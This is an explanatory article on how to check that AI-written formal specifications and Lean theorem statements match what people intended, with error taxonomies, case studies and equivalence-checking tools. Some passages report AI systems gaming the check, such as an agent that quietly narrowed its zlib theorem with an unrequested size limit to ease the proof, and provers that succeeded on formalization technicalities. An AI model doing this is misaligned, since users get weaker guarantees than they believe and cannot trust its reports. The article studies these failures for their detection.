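# How to check that an AI-written formal specification means what people intended

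## What a proof checker does not check

Formal verification uses proofs that a computer can check step by step to show that a mathematical claim is true or that a program or machine behaves as it should. It starts with a formal specification, which states what must hold in a language with exact rules of meaning. For decades specialists wrote the specification and the proof by hand, which was slow and expensive. AI systems now do much of this work. They translate theorems, program requirements and safety rules from ordinary language into formal language, which researchers call autoformalization, and they find the proofs.

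A proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct, but not whether the formal specification means what its author or user intended. That intention exists only in somebody's head or in an English sentence that is not part of the checker's input. A specification that matches the intention is called faithful. An unfaithful specification can pass every automatic check and have a correct proof, even though the proof establishes something other than what was intended.

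### How a computer checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check has so many steps that people leave it to software. Theorems with formal proofs include the four-color theorem, the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and Fermat's Last Theorem.

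Lean, which is also a programming language, is the proof checker that AI developers use most. Its users build on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that human experts review. According to MIT lecture notes from spring 2026, Mathlib contains more than 266,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions.

Lean first checks the statement to be proved by looking up every name in it and making sure the parts fit together. It would reject a statement that adds a number to a triangle, for example. A statement that passes this check compiles, but it may still be false, just as a grammatical English sentence may be. A person or an AI system then builds a proof, usually with tactics, which are small programs that search for the next steps. The kernel, a part of Lean, tests each step of the finished proof against the rules of logic. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de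 Moura (2026), says such a kernel should be a few thousand lines long, small enough for people to audit completely. Nobody has to trust the tactics or the AI system that built the proof, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks those rules.

A solver, by contrast, is a program that decides automatically whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. To verify software, a tool turns the program and its specification into formulas, adds the claim that the program violates the specification, and passes everything to the solver. If the formulas cannot all be true, the program meets the specification. If they can, the solver returns values that make them true, which give a concrete case of failure. The user writes no proof, but solvers sometimes give up on hard formulas. De Moura also complains that harmless rewording of a specification can break a proof that used to succeed.

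Both kinds of tool work only on symbols and their definitions. Many Lean files give the English version of a theorem in a comment above the code, but Lean ignores comments. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, lists increasingly strict checks. The last uses a tool called comparator, which compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and runs the proof through several independently written kernels to guard against bugs in any one of them. Even then, the manual lists human error in the trusted copy as a remaining risk.

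### Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard defines a Lean statement with the name `FermatsLastTheorem` and this content:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n+b^n ≠ c^n`

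The statement means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, start at 0. If a, b and c are 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. The fix is to require a, b and c to be greater than 0, a condition that mathematicians often leave unstated because everyone knows it.

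Lean does not check whether a definition's name matches what it defines. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it is not the Riemann hypothesis.

Still, this mistake is fairly harmless. The statement is false, so the kernel will reject any attempted proof, and whoever tries to prove it is likely to find out why it is false.

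### A wrong statement with a correct proof

A formal statement that misses the intended meaning is worse when it is true. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built such a case on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture, which remains open, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A faithful formal version states that for each such number n there are primes p and q with p + q = n. Karazoupis replaced that equation with p + q − n = 0. The two are equivalent for integers, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below 0, so p + q − n is also 0 whenever p + q is less than n. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even number from 6 upward, and the altered statement has a very short proof. All six kernels in the test accepted it. When Karazoupis redid the sums with exact integers, the pair failed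 for 999,997 of 999,998 target numbers. The kernels correctly certified a true theorem, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

That was a demonstration, and a careful reader would catch it, but the same thing happens by accident. The mathematician John Baez reported that Aristotle, a proof-finding system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof for problem 480 in the collection of questions left by Paul Erdős. The proof relied on an error in the formalization. Terence Tao, also a mathematician, warned in a 2026 post that small errors in a formal statement can let a claim be "proven on a technicality", a particular risk when AI has written the statement as well as the proof.

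Sometimes it is unclear which statement the source intended. When Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in November 2025, Buzzard first asked, in the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), for somebody who knew the problem to confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof and the formalization of that version were correct, but they did not address the harder question from the original paper.

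A faithful formal statement does not validate the written argument that comes with it, either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying text. Their criticism applies to the text. Whether the checked theorem is the intended one depends on its formal statement, which OpenAI took, with only technical adaptations, from a collection that predates the proof.

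### Six ways to get a statement wrong

Most mistranslations fall into a handful of types. The examples below are deliberately simple.

| Error | What the author meant | What the formal statement means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped assumption | Every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes | Every even number is a sum of two primes | False: 2 is not |
| Changed domain | For all integers, x − y + y = x | The same for natural numbers, where 3 − 5 is 0 | False: 3 − 5 + 5 gives 5 |
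| Swapped quantifier | For every number there is a larger one | There is one number larger than every number | False |
| Conclusion too weak | A number is divisible by 6 exactly when it is divisible by 2 and by 3 | If a number is divisible by 6, it is divisible by 2 and by 3 | True, but half the claim |
| Contradictory assumptions | Every number above 10 and below 20 has some property | Every number below 10 and above 20 has it | True, because there are no such numbers |
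| Misleading definition | There are infinitely many primes | The same sentence, with "prime" defined as "odd" | True, but about odd numbers |

A statement with contradictory assumptions is vacuously true, because any conclusion follows from assumptions that nothing can meet. Such a statement constrains nothing, so a proof of it gives no information.

Real cases are harder to spot. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, led by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, and prints several of its own errors next to the corrections. One definition, meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, also required the coefficients above the polynomial's degree to be odd. Those are always 0, which is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition, and any theorem that assumed such a polynomial would have been vacuous. In Erdős problem 944, which is about whether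 graphs with certain properties exist, the formalizer had fixed the set of vertices in advance, although the problem allows each graph to have its own. Another entry used Lean's built-in notion of a "partition" to split a group into subgroups, but for subgroups that notion requires only that the pieces together generate the group, not that they cover it.

Language models also write statements whose conclusions are too weak. Two Lean experts reviewed 100 model-written statements for *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), and one type of error they describe is an "if and only if" formalized in only one direction. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into 28 categories and gives the arithmetic traps their own class because the code compiles and looks like ordinary mathematics.

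*Formal Conjectures* reports the causes of 291 faulty statements that its maintainers had fixed. In 140, the formalizer had misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis or choosing the wrong quantifier. Another 103 came from the way Lean represents numbers and operators, and 9 from syntax slips such as a misplaced bracket. The remaining 39 came from the source text, usually because it left a convention unstated or had changed through repeated copying. In one of these, Erdős problem 728, the published question lacked an upper bound and was trivial as written. These figures cover only the errors that somebody noticed, so they probably undercount the subtle ones. An audit of 100 statements from an early release found 14 that were unfaithful.

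### Specifications for programs and machines

A software specification often has a precondition, which must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. For a routine that computes square roots, the precondition might be that the input is not negative, and the postcondition that the result squared equals the input to within a stated rounding error. Engineers can test a postcondition on chosen inputs, check it on each run, or prove it for all inputs that meet the precondition.

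Errors similar to those in the table occur here too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a model-written specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. Its postcondition required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repetitions. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to contain the common elements. A faulty precondition can do more damage, because if no input meets it, every program satisfies the specification.

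De Moura describes a milder case. An AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The theorem covers only files smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. No user asked for that limit, but the AI added it because it made the proof easier. The theorem also doesn't establish that compression makes files smaller, which is presumably its main purpose for users.

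Preconditions and postconditions suit programs that start, compute and stop. An elevator controller is supposed to keep running, so its designers need statements about time, and for these they use temporal logic. Three of its operators do most of the work:

- "Always" requires something to hold at every moment: always, if the elevator is moving, its doors are closed.
- "Eventually" requires something to hold at some moment, now or later: the elevator eventually reaches the ground floor.
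- "Until" requires one thing to hold up to the moment when another does: the doors stay closed until the elevator has stopped.

Each rule is easy to misjudge. An elevator that never moves satisfies the first rule. One that takes a year to arrive satisfies the second, because "eventually" sets no deadline. The standard "until" also requires the elevator to stop at some point, which the English sentence may or may not imply. Such details matter for Guaranteed Safe AI, a research program whose goal is to prove AI systems safe in the physical world.

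seL4 is an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Its developers have long argued that anyone who worries about the proof should worry about its assumptions first, because computers are very good at checking proofs.

### When AI writes the proof

Until recently, the person who proved a formal theorem had usually worked with its statement for months. This helped catch bad definitions, which tend to make a proof fail or go through suspiciously easily, because a human notices when that happens. An AI system that has to produce a proof the kernel accepts does not have the same reason to question an easy one.

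Buzzard's post on Xena discusses 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the theorem stated in Lean is a corollary from the same paper.

Anthropic's formalization of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of code. Nobody will read them, and nobody needs to if the kernel is sound. People do have to read the statement, which takes about two lines, and the definitions it depends on. In this case the definitions are elementary, and Mathlib's maintainers have checked a version of the statement. De Moura expects a similar division of work in software, with specification becoming engineers' main work as AI takes over the rest.

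But some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard counted around 5,600 lines of definitions behind the statement, in a library that AI wrote. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

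## What it means for a formal statement to match an intention

We can define faithfulness exactly by treating the intention and the specification as sets of behaviors. For a program that takes an input and returns an output, a behavior is a pair of an input and an output. The intention is the set of pairs the user would accept, and the specification is the set of pairs that satisfy it. The specification is faithful when the two sets are equal.

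Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, use this definition and apply it to a small programming task. The program receives a list of numbers and must return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Positions count from 0, so for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 the answer is 1. A specification for this task can go wrong in two directions:

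- It is too permissive if it admits a pair the user did not intend. One model-written specification accepts the right position but also accepts −1 for every list. A buggy program that never compares the first two numbers returns −1 for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, and it passes.
- It is too strict if it excludes a pair the user did intend. Another version requires the answer to be a position where the numbers drop, so it rejects −1 even for 1, 2, 3, where −1 is correct.

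The same specification can have both faults, on different inputs.

Adding a precondition makes a specification more permissive, because any output is allowed for inputs that fail the precondition. For example, the zlib theorem has a size limit, so a program that corrupts every file above a gigabyte would still satisfy it.

Input–output pairs also leave things out, such as how long a program takes. For an elevator controller, which never finishes, a behavior has to be a whole history of the elevator's movements. The definition stays the same, except that the sets contain histories instead of pairs.

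Theorems need more care, because many have no inputs or outputs and are just true or false. Bastounis and colleagues compare "there are infinitely many odd numbers" with "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are true, so each can be proved from the other and they are equivalent by that test, but nobody who meant the first would accept the second. A comparison of theorems therefore has to check which objects the assumptions pick out and what the conclusion claims about them. *AIProver* (2026) describes an AI system for formalizing research mathematics that instructs its model to give the formal theorem the same hypotheses and conclusion as the informal one. If the assumptions cover too few objects, or the conclusion claims too little about them, the theorem is weaker than intended. If the assumptions cover too many objects, or the conclusion claims too much, the theorem is stronger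 than intended and often false.

Only the user knows the intended set, so every practical check uses a substitute for it, such as examples, a trusted formalization or the English text.

### "Sound" and "complete" have two meanings

Researchers often call the two halves of faithfulness soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits only what is intended, and complete if it admits everything intended. Lahiri reverses the terms, calling a specification sound if it does not reject valid programs and complete if it rejects invalid ones. The common-elements specification, which an empty list satisfies, is therefore sound but incomplete in Lahiri's terms, and complete but unsound in those of Dai and colleagues.

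Both uses of "unsound" make sense. Dai and colleagues treat a specification as a filter, so it is unsound if it lets something bad through. Lahiri treats it as a claim about correct programs, so it is unsound if it is false for any correct program. But a high soundness score can then mean that specifications catch bugs in one paper and that they raise no false alarms in another. The terms "too permissive" and "too strict" avoid this confusion.

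### When the intention is unclear or unsettled

The definition assumes that there is one intended set. Lahiri gives an example of a request that seems clear but has two readings: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while the other drops every number that occurs more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. Language models typically write a program for the first reading. Each reading has its own faithful specification, and the sentence alone does not show which one the user wants. Dai and colleagues define the intention behind an ambiguous text as the reading the user has in mind. A formalizer who chooses the more common reading is therefore wrong whenever the user meant the other.

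A specification can follow the right reading and still allow wrong results. For the second reading, Lahiri offers a postcondition requiring that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. This correctly rules out 1, 2, 3, 4. But it admits 4, 3, 1, and it even admits 1, 1, 3, 4, which contains a duplicate.

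The user would surely reject 1, 1, 3, 4, but may have no opinion about 4, 3, 1. If order does not matter to the user, the intention includes both orders, and a specification that requires the original order is too strict. If the user has never thought about order, there is no fact yet about which specification is right. One way to extend the definition is to use two sets, the pairs the user would definitely accept and the larger set of pairs the user would not definitely reject. Any specification that includes the first set and stays within the second is compatible with what the user has decided so far. Choosing one of these specifications is a new decision, and an AI system that chooses without telling the user makes that decision on the user's behalf. TiCoder, which settles such questions by showing users test cases, lets them answer "Undef" as well as "Yes" and "No".

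Users also change their minds when they see the consequences. Suppose someone asks for the second reading, runs the program on a customer list and finds that everyone who signed up twice is missing. The user now wants one copy of each. They may have wanted that all along and expressed it badly, or the requirement may have changed, and they may not know which. The set definition can only clearly determine whether a specification matches an intention at a particular time. If the requirement has changed, the specification that used to match it no longer does, and a proof that the program meets that specification is still valid but no longer useful.

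### Fidelity to the text and to the purpose

Lahiri distinguishes translating a complete text, where the goal is to preserve everything it says, from inferring what a person wants when their request is incomplete. A formal statement can match the text exactly and still disappoint the people who care about the problem.

A formal statement can match the written problem but differ from the one most experts had in mind, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The official statement of the prize problem, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, offers several alternatives, one of which allows an outside force to act on the fluid. The description of the Lean code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* matches that alternative. It says that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts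 forever. But the journalist Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, in September 2026, that most experts had been thinking about a fluid without a force. By then, three mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without one. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considered the prize problem settled and the main problem still open. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach with a force, replied that all known fluids are under some force, so including one makes sense. In November, Terence Tao reported that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had proved blowup without a force as well.

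This gap was between Fefferman's wording and what most of the field wanted to know, so a better translation into Lean would not have closed it.

Even being faithful to the text is different from copying its words. *AIProver* lists formalizing "the gloss instead of the notion" as one of three mistakes that account for most of its system's failures. A gloss is an informal explanation that tells the reader which concept the author means. For example, a paper may describe a connected graph as one in which you can walk between any two points. Taken literally, this description includes a graph with no points, because there are no two points to fail the test, but Mathlib's definition requires a connected graph to have at least one point.

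Questions pose a different problem, because a proof checker needs a statement. *Sage* (2026), which describes a system for correcting the meaning of formalizations, separates texts that assert something from texts that ask for something, such as "find all numbers x with x² = 4". A formal version can state that the solutions are exactly 2 and −2, but this adds an answer that was not in the question. It can instead state that there is a set containing exactly the solutions, but this has a worthless proof that just takes the set of all x with x² = 4. *Sage* describes three strategies for such questions, each with a different trade-off between matching the source and giving a prover something usable.

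### A faithful statement with a different proof

Whether a formal statement is faithful to the original is also a separate question from whether its proof is. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In one, the formal theorem is already fixed and correct, and the AI system uses a written proof as a guide to find any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the system has to translate the whole text, including every definition, lemma and step of reasoning.

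Success at the first task is no evidence that the written proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This is to be expected, because a faithful translation of a wrong argument would not compile.

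They then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation that sets the derivative of an unknown φ in a fixed direction equal to a known F. The paper states that for any m, a bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F gives a bound on the first m derivatives of φ. The closest result in the Lean code needs a bound on the first m + 5. The paper splits F into waves and gets a sum whose terms shrink with the third power of the frequency, which is enough for the sum to converge in two dimensions. The Lean code relies on an auxiliary result that uses the fourth power, which requires one more derivative. In a second example, a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a substantially different argument.

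This does not put the theorem in doubt, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct. The Lean lemma already assumes that F has derivatives of every order, so requiring a fifth excludes no function and only weakens the bound. The kernel accepted the complete proof, so the bounds it uses are strong enough. They also do not claim to have found an error in the written proof. Hansen said, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," and added that they are not saying it is correct either (Reed, 2026, *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*).

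They do undermine the use of the Lean code as evidence for the written argument. When OpenAI announced the result, Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That is a fair description of the Lean proof, but readers could easily have applied it to the paper. Reed errs in the other direction by suggesting that nobody should treat the result as settled until the mismatch is resolved. OpenAI says the repository contains formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorems but not if it includes every numbered estimate.

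Any valid proof is enough to show that a theorem is true, but mathematicians who want to learn a technique or reuse a lemma from the written proof need that argument to be right too. Some projects therefore ask for a formalization that is faithful to both the statement and the proof. The instructions to the model in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) require a faithful statement and a literal translation of the pen-and-paper proof. If the faithful statement is too hard to prove, the model must leave the proof open with Lean's placeholder `sorry` rather than prove an unfaithful statement.

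### Is resolving ambiguity harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate faithfully in every case, however capable it is. Their argument starts from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. The argument has six steps:

1. A textbook gives a computer-generated list of equations of the form p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0, where p is a polynomial with integer coefficients. For one of them, it defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
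2. The remark presupposes that N exists, which is not always so. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no such N.
3. A trustworthy translator always answers. It gives a faithful translation if N exists, and replies that the statement cannot be translated if N does not.
4. The translator's answers would therefore settle, for every equation on the list, whether N exists.
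5. No program can settle that. For any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops, and nine unknowns are enough. Asking whether some n leaves the equation without a solution then amounts to asking whether some input makes a program run forever. Even a machine that could look up the answer to every halting question could not always answer this one.
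6. Definitions with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" make the problem harder still, without limit.

From this they conclude, informally, that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". More precisely, they rank problems by how many nested limits a computation needs to solve them, and no finite number is enough for faithful autoformalization.

Trying translations until Lean accepts one does not answer the argument. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. For the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, a translation that uses this function sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though it is about a number that was never defined.

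The second and third steps are easier to dispute than the fifth and sixth, whose mathematics builds on well-established theorems. A translator can include the claim that N exists in the formal statement without knowing whether it is true: "there is a smallest such n, and the r computed from it satisfies the equation." Bertrand Russell analyzed phrases such as "the present king of France" in this way in 1905. If N does not exist, the resulting statement is false but still has a meaning. The difficulty is then in proving the statement, and the proof may have to stay open. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably object that the textbook assumes N's existence rather than asserting it. But their conclusion depends on treating the sentence as untranslatable, and mathematicians could reasonably prefer a false translation to no translation.

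The third step also does not apply to a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know" or asks the author, so the argument does not rule out a system that never mistranslates but sometimes abstains. Bastounis and colleagues say they will publish work on designing trustworthy systems of this kind.

"Ambiguity" is also a surprising word for the textbook example, because the definition of N has only one reading and a mathematical fact is missing. "Remove duplicates" has more than one reading. Asking the user a short question would reveal which list they want, but unlimited computing power would not.

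### What a worst-case result means for ordinary texts

An impossibility theorem of this kind shows that every translator that always gives an answer fails on some text. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether anyone would ever write that text. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs. Similarly, no method can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof, but AI systems have proved famous conjectures.

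The errors people find in practice are mostly simpler. Of the 291 faulty statements corrected in *Formal Conjectures*, 140 misrepresented the source and 103 came from how Lean represents numbers and operators. The second group includes errors caused by Lean's default values, which the textbook example exploits. A default value can make the translation of a simple subtraction wrong as easily as that of an undecidable definition.

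Bastounis and colleagues cite a failure on ordinary texts. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. One Lean user looked at a book in which Meta reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Another found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib. Both reports are comments from an online discussion, and nobody has presented them as a systematic audit. Bastounis and colleagues blame the method of guessing until Lean accepts the code, and note that other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Their explanation is plausible, but it does not depend on the impossibility theorem, since experts found the errors by reading the code.

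Neither OpenAI nor other mathematicians appear to have published a reply to the comparison or the impossibility argument, which have so far drawn mainly press coverage.

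## Comparing with a formalization people already trust

Faithfulness is easiest to check when people have already written and reviewed a formal version of the same statement. This reference formalization stands in for what people intended, so we can compare the AI's Lean statement with it and ignore the English text. Many benchmarks include references, and people working on large formalization projects often state the main theorems in Lean before anyone proves them there.

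The comparison is still hard because one theorem has many correct formalizations. They may name variables differently, order the assumptions differently or rely on different library definitions. In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had four experts judge 200 AI-written statements, each paired with its reference formalization. The experts considered 70 of the pairs equivalent, but none of the 70 had identical text. BLEU, a machine-translation score based on overlapping wording, accepted only 17 of the 70 at its best setting, along with 10 pairs that were not equivalent.

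### Computation is too narrow and provability too broad

Lean has its own notion of sameness, called definitional equality. Two expressions are definitionally equal if they become identical once Lean has renamed variables, unfolded definitions and computed what it can. By this standard, 1 + 1 = 2 is the same statement as 2 = 2, but x + y = z differs from y + x = z because swapping the two numbers takes a theorem. Even n + 0 and 0 + n differ, because Lean's definition of addition reduces n + 0 to n immediately, while 0 + n = n needs a proof. In the test by Liu and colleagues, definitional equality accepted only 8 of the 70 equivalent pairs.

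An alternative test, which counts two statements as equivalent if each can be proved from the other, accepts too many pairs, as the example of the odd and prime numbers from Bastounis and colleagues showed. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *SemantEq*. Mathlib contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. To prove "if 5 is prime, then the square root of 2 is irrational", a prover can ignore the assumption and cite the theorem about the square root. It can prove the converse the same way, so the test counts any two theorems that the prover can prove as equivalent.

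This problem gets worse as provers improve, because a stronger prover can separately prove more unrelated statements. For example, if someone proves Goldbach's conjecture, the altered version that Karazoupis built will be provably equivalent to the real one. In *ProofBridge* (2025), which describes a system for translating proofs into Lean, Gemini 2.5 Pro tries to prove that the generated theorem and the reference imply each other. It first tries definitional equality, which avoids this problem, but a general proof of the two implications does not.

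A useful test therefore has to be looser than definitional equality but stricter than provable equivalence. BEq, BEq+ and SemantEq are all designed to do this by restricting how one statement can be derived from the other.

### BEq: proofs with limited tools

Liu and colleagues introduced BEq, short for Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence. It works as follows:

1. Assume the reference is true, using Lean's placeholder `sorry` in place of its proof.
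2. Try to prove the candidate with `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library and the available assumptions for something that finishes the proof at once.
3. If that fails, have a language model write short proofs that use the reference and only eleven permitted tactics. In the main test it got 16 attempts.
4. Swap the two statements and repeat. Accept the pair only if both directions succeed.

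One example is the theorem that a finite group with an even number of elements contains an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. In the reference, the condition is that the number of elements is "even", while in the candidate it is that the number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. The proof of the candidate has two lines. The first turns "remainder 0" into "even", and the second applies the reference. Such a short proof is good evidence that the two statements mean the same thing, because all the group theory comes from the reference.

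BEq accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the other 130. Its precision, the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, was 100%, and its recall, the share of equivalent pairs that it accepted, was 73%. The language model contributed little, since `exact?` alone accepted 47 pairs. When Liu and colleagues lifted the limit on tactics and let the model sample 16 varied proofs, recall stayed the same and the method accepted three pairs that weren't equivalent.

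BEq also caught an error that experts could easily miss. Two formalizations of "sin(π/12) is an algebraic number" looked almost identical, but one used `pi` where Lean's name for the constant is `Real.pi`. Lean treated `pi` as a variable, so that version means that sin(x/12) is algebraic for every real number x, which is false.

Of the 19 equivalent pairs that BEq missed, Liu and colleagues attribute 10 to the language model. The other 9 came from differences that are important in Lean but hardly matter to a mathematician. For example, to state that infinitely many primes leave remainder 5 when divided by 6, one formalization defined a set of numbers and the other defined a new type, and BEq could not show that the two statements were equivalent.

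### BEq+: fixed strategies instead of a model

BEq needs a language model with 20 billion parameters, and its verdict depends on what that model happens to write. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025), Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues introduced BEq+, which replaces the model with a fixed list of strategies that runs on an ordinary processor. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), describes the procedure for each direction. BEq+ first tries `exact?` and checks that the resulting proof uses the assumed statement. If this fails, it matches the assumed statement's conclusion to the goal and tries to show that the goal's assumptions are enough to apply the statement. If that also fails, it derives the assumed statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact and tries to finish the proof from there.

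To test BEq+, Poiroux and colleagues built ProofNetVerif from their own manual evaluations of AI-written formalizations. Each of its 3,752 entries has an English statement, a reference, a candidate and a human verdict on whether the candidate is faithful to the English. The verdict is positive for 1,142 of them. On this data BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%. Its first strategy alone never accepted a wrong candidate, but its recall was only 30.9%. BEq+ accepted 62.5% of the faithful candidates when the reference had fewer than 115 characters, but only 29.6% when the reference had more than 165.

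Poiroux and colleagues print one of the false acceptances, which concerns the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form x + yi where x and y are whole numbers. The reference states that if one ordinary integer divides another among the Gaussian integers, it also divides it among the ordinary integers. The candidate states that if a divides b, then a divides b. This is trivially true and misses the point of the exercise, but Lean's automatic simplification was strong enough to prove each statement from the other.

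Requiring a proof to mention the assumed statement does not solve the problem, because a script can name the statement without the finished proof using it. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space (a space with a notion of distance) have disjoint open neighborhoods. The candidate concludes only that two closed sets with no common points are disjoint, which repeats its assumption. To derive the reference from the candidate, the BEq+ script names the candidate as a way to show that the sets are disjoint. But the reference already assumes that they are, so Lean used that assumption instead, and a library theorem then proved the reference.

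### SemantEq: a fixed set of allowed changes

BEq and BEq+ restrict how a program searches for a proof. Li and colleagues instead define in advance which changes to a statement are allowed, whatever program finds them. Two statements are equivalent in their sense, called SemantEq, if a chain of allowed steps leads from the first to the second and another chain leads back. There are four kinds of step:

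- **Logical rearrangement** reorganizes the parts of a statement without adding or losing any, for example by turning "A and B" into "B and A".
- **Bridge rewriting** replaces an expression using a library theorem that states an equation or an "if and only if". Li and colleagues call such a theorem a bridge. One example is the theorem that a number is even if and only if it leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2.
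- **A change of variables** fills in a variable or adds a new one. From a claim about every number x, it can produce the same claim about 2y for every y.
- **Structural weakening** makes the claim weaker by a purely logical move, such as dropping B from "A and B" or adding an assumption.

The last two may lose information, which is why SemantEq requires a chain in each direction. A chain can go from "A and B" to A by dropping B, but it can't go back unless bridges supply B. Li and colleagues prove that any two statements linked by chains in both directions are logically equivalent. They also prove that the converse fails without bridges. "Every natural number is at least 0" is logically equivalent to the same claim with "and every natural number equals itself" added, but no chain without bridges leads from the first to the second.

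A problem from the 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows how a chain works. The task is to prove that the average of the 90 numbers 2 sin 2°, 4 sin 4°, …, 180 sin 180° is cot 1°. The reference divides the whole sum by 90, and the candidate divides each term by 90. In ordinary notation, with k running from 1 to 90, the chain is:

1. The reference: (1/90) · Σ 2k sin(2k°) = 1/tan 1°.
2. The bridge (1/a) · b = b/a turns this into (Σ 2k sin(2k°)) / 90 = 1/tan 1°.
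3. The bridge for dividing a sum term by term gives the candidate: Σ (2k sin(2k°) / 90) = 1/tan 1°.

Both steps are reversible, so the chain also leads from the candidate back to the reference. Neither step uses any facts about sines or tangents, and the chain would work even if the identity were false. The proofs about 5 and the square root of 2, by contrast, work only because both statements are true.

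The definition assumes that the equations in a good library connect different ways of making the same claim. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Mathlib's equations do not always do this. They also point out a loophole. Some equations apply only under certain conditions, and if the library can prove those conditions, such an equation may connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. In practice, much therefore depends on the programs that check the proofs.

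### Searching for chains and auditing them

The first of these programs, SemantEq-Eval, searches for chains without a language model and typically takes about two seconds per pair. It inspects the proof term, the fully explicit proof that Lean's kernel checks, because the shorter tactic script can hide what a proof uses.

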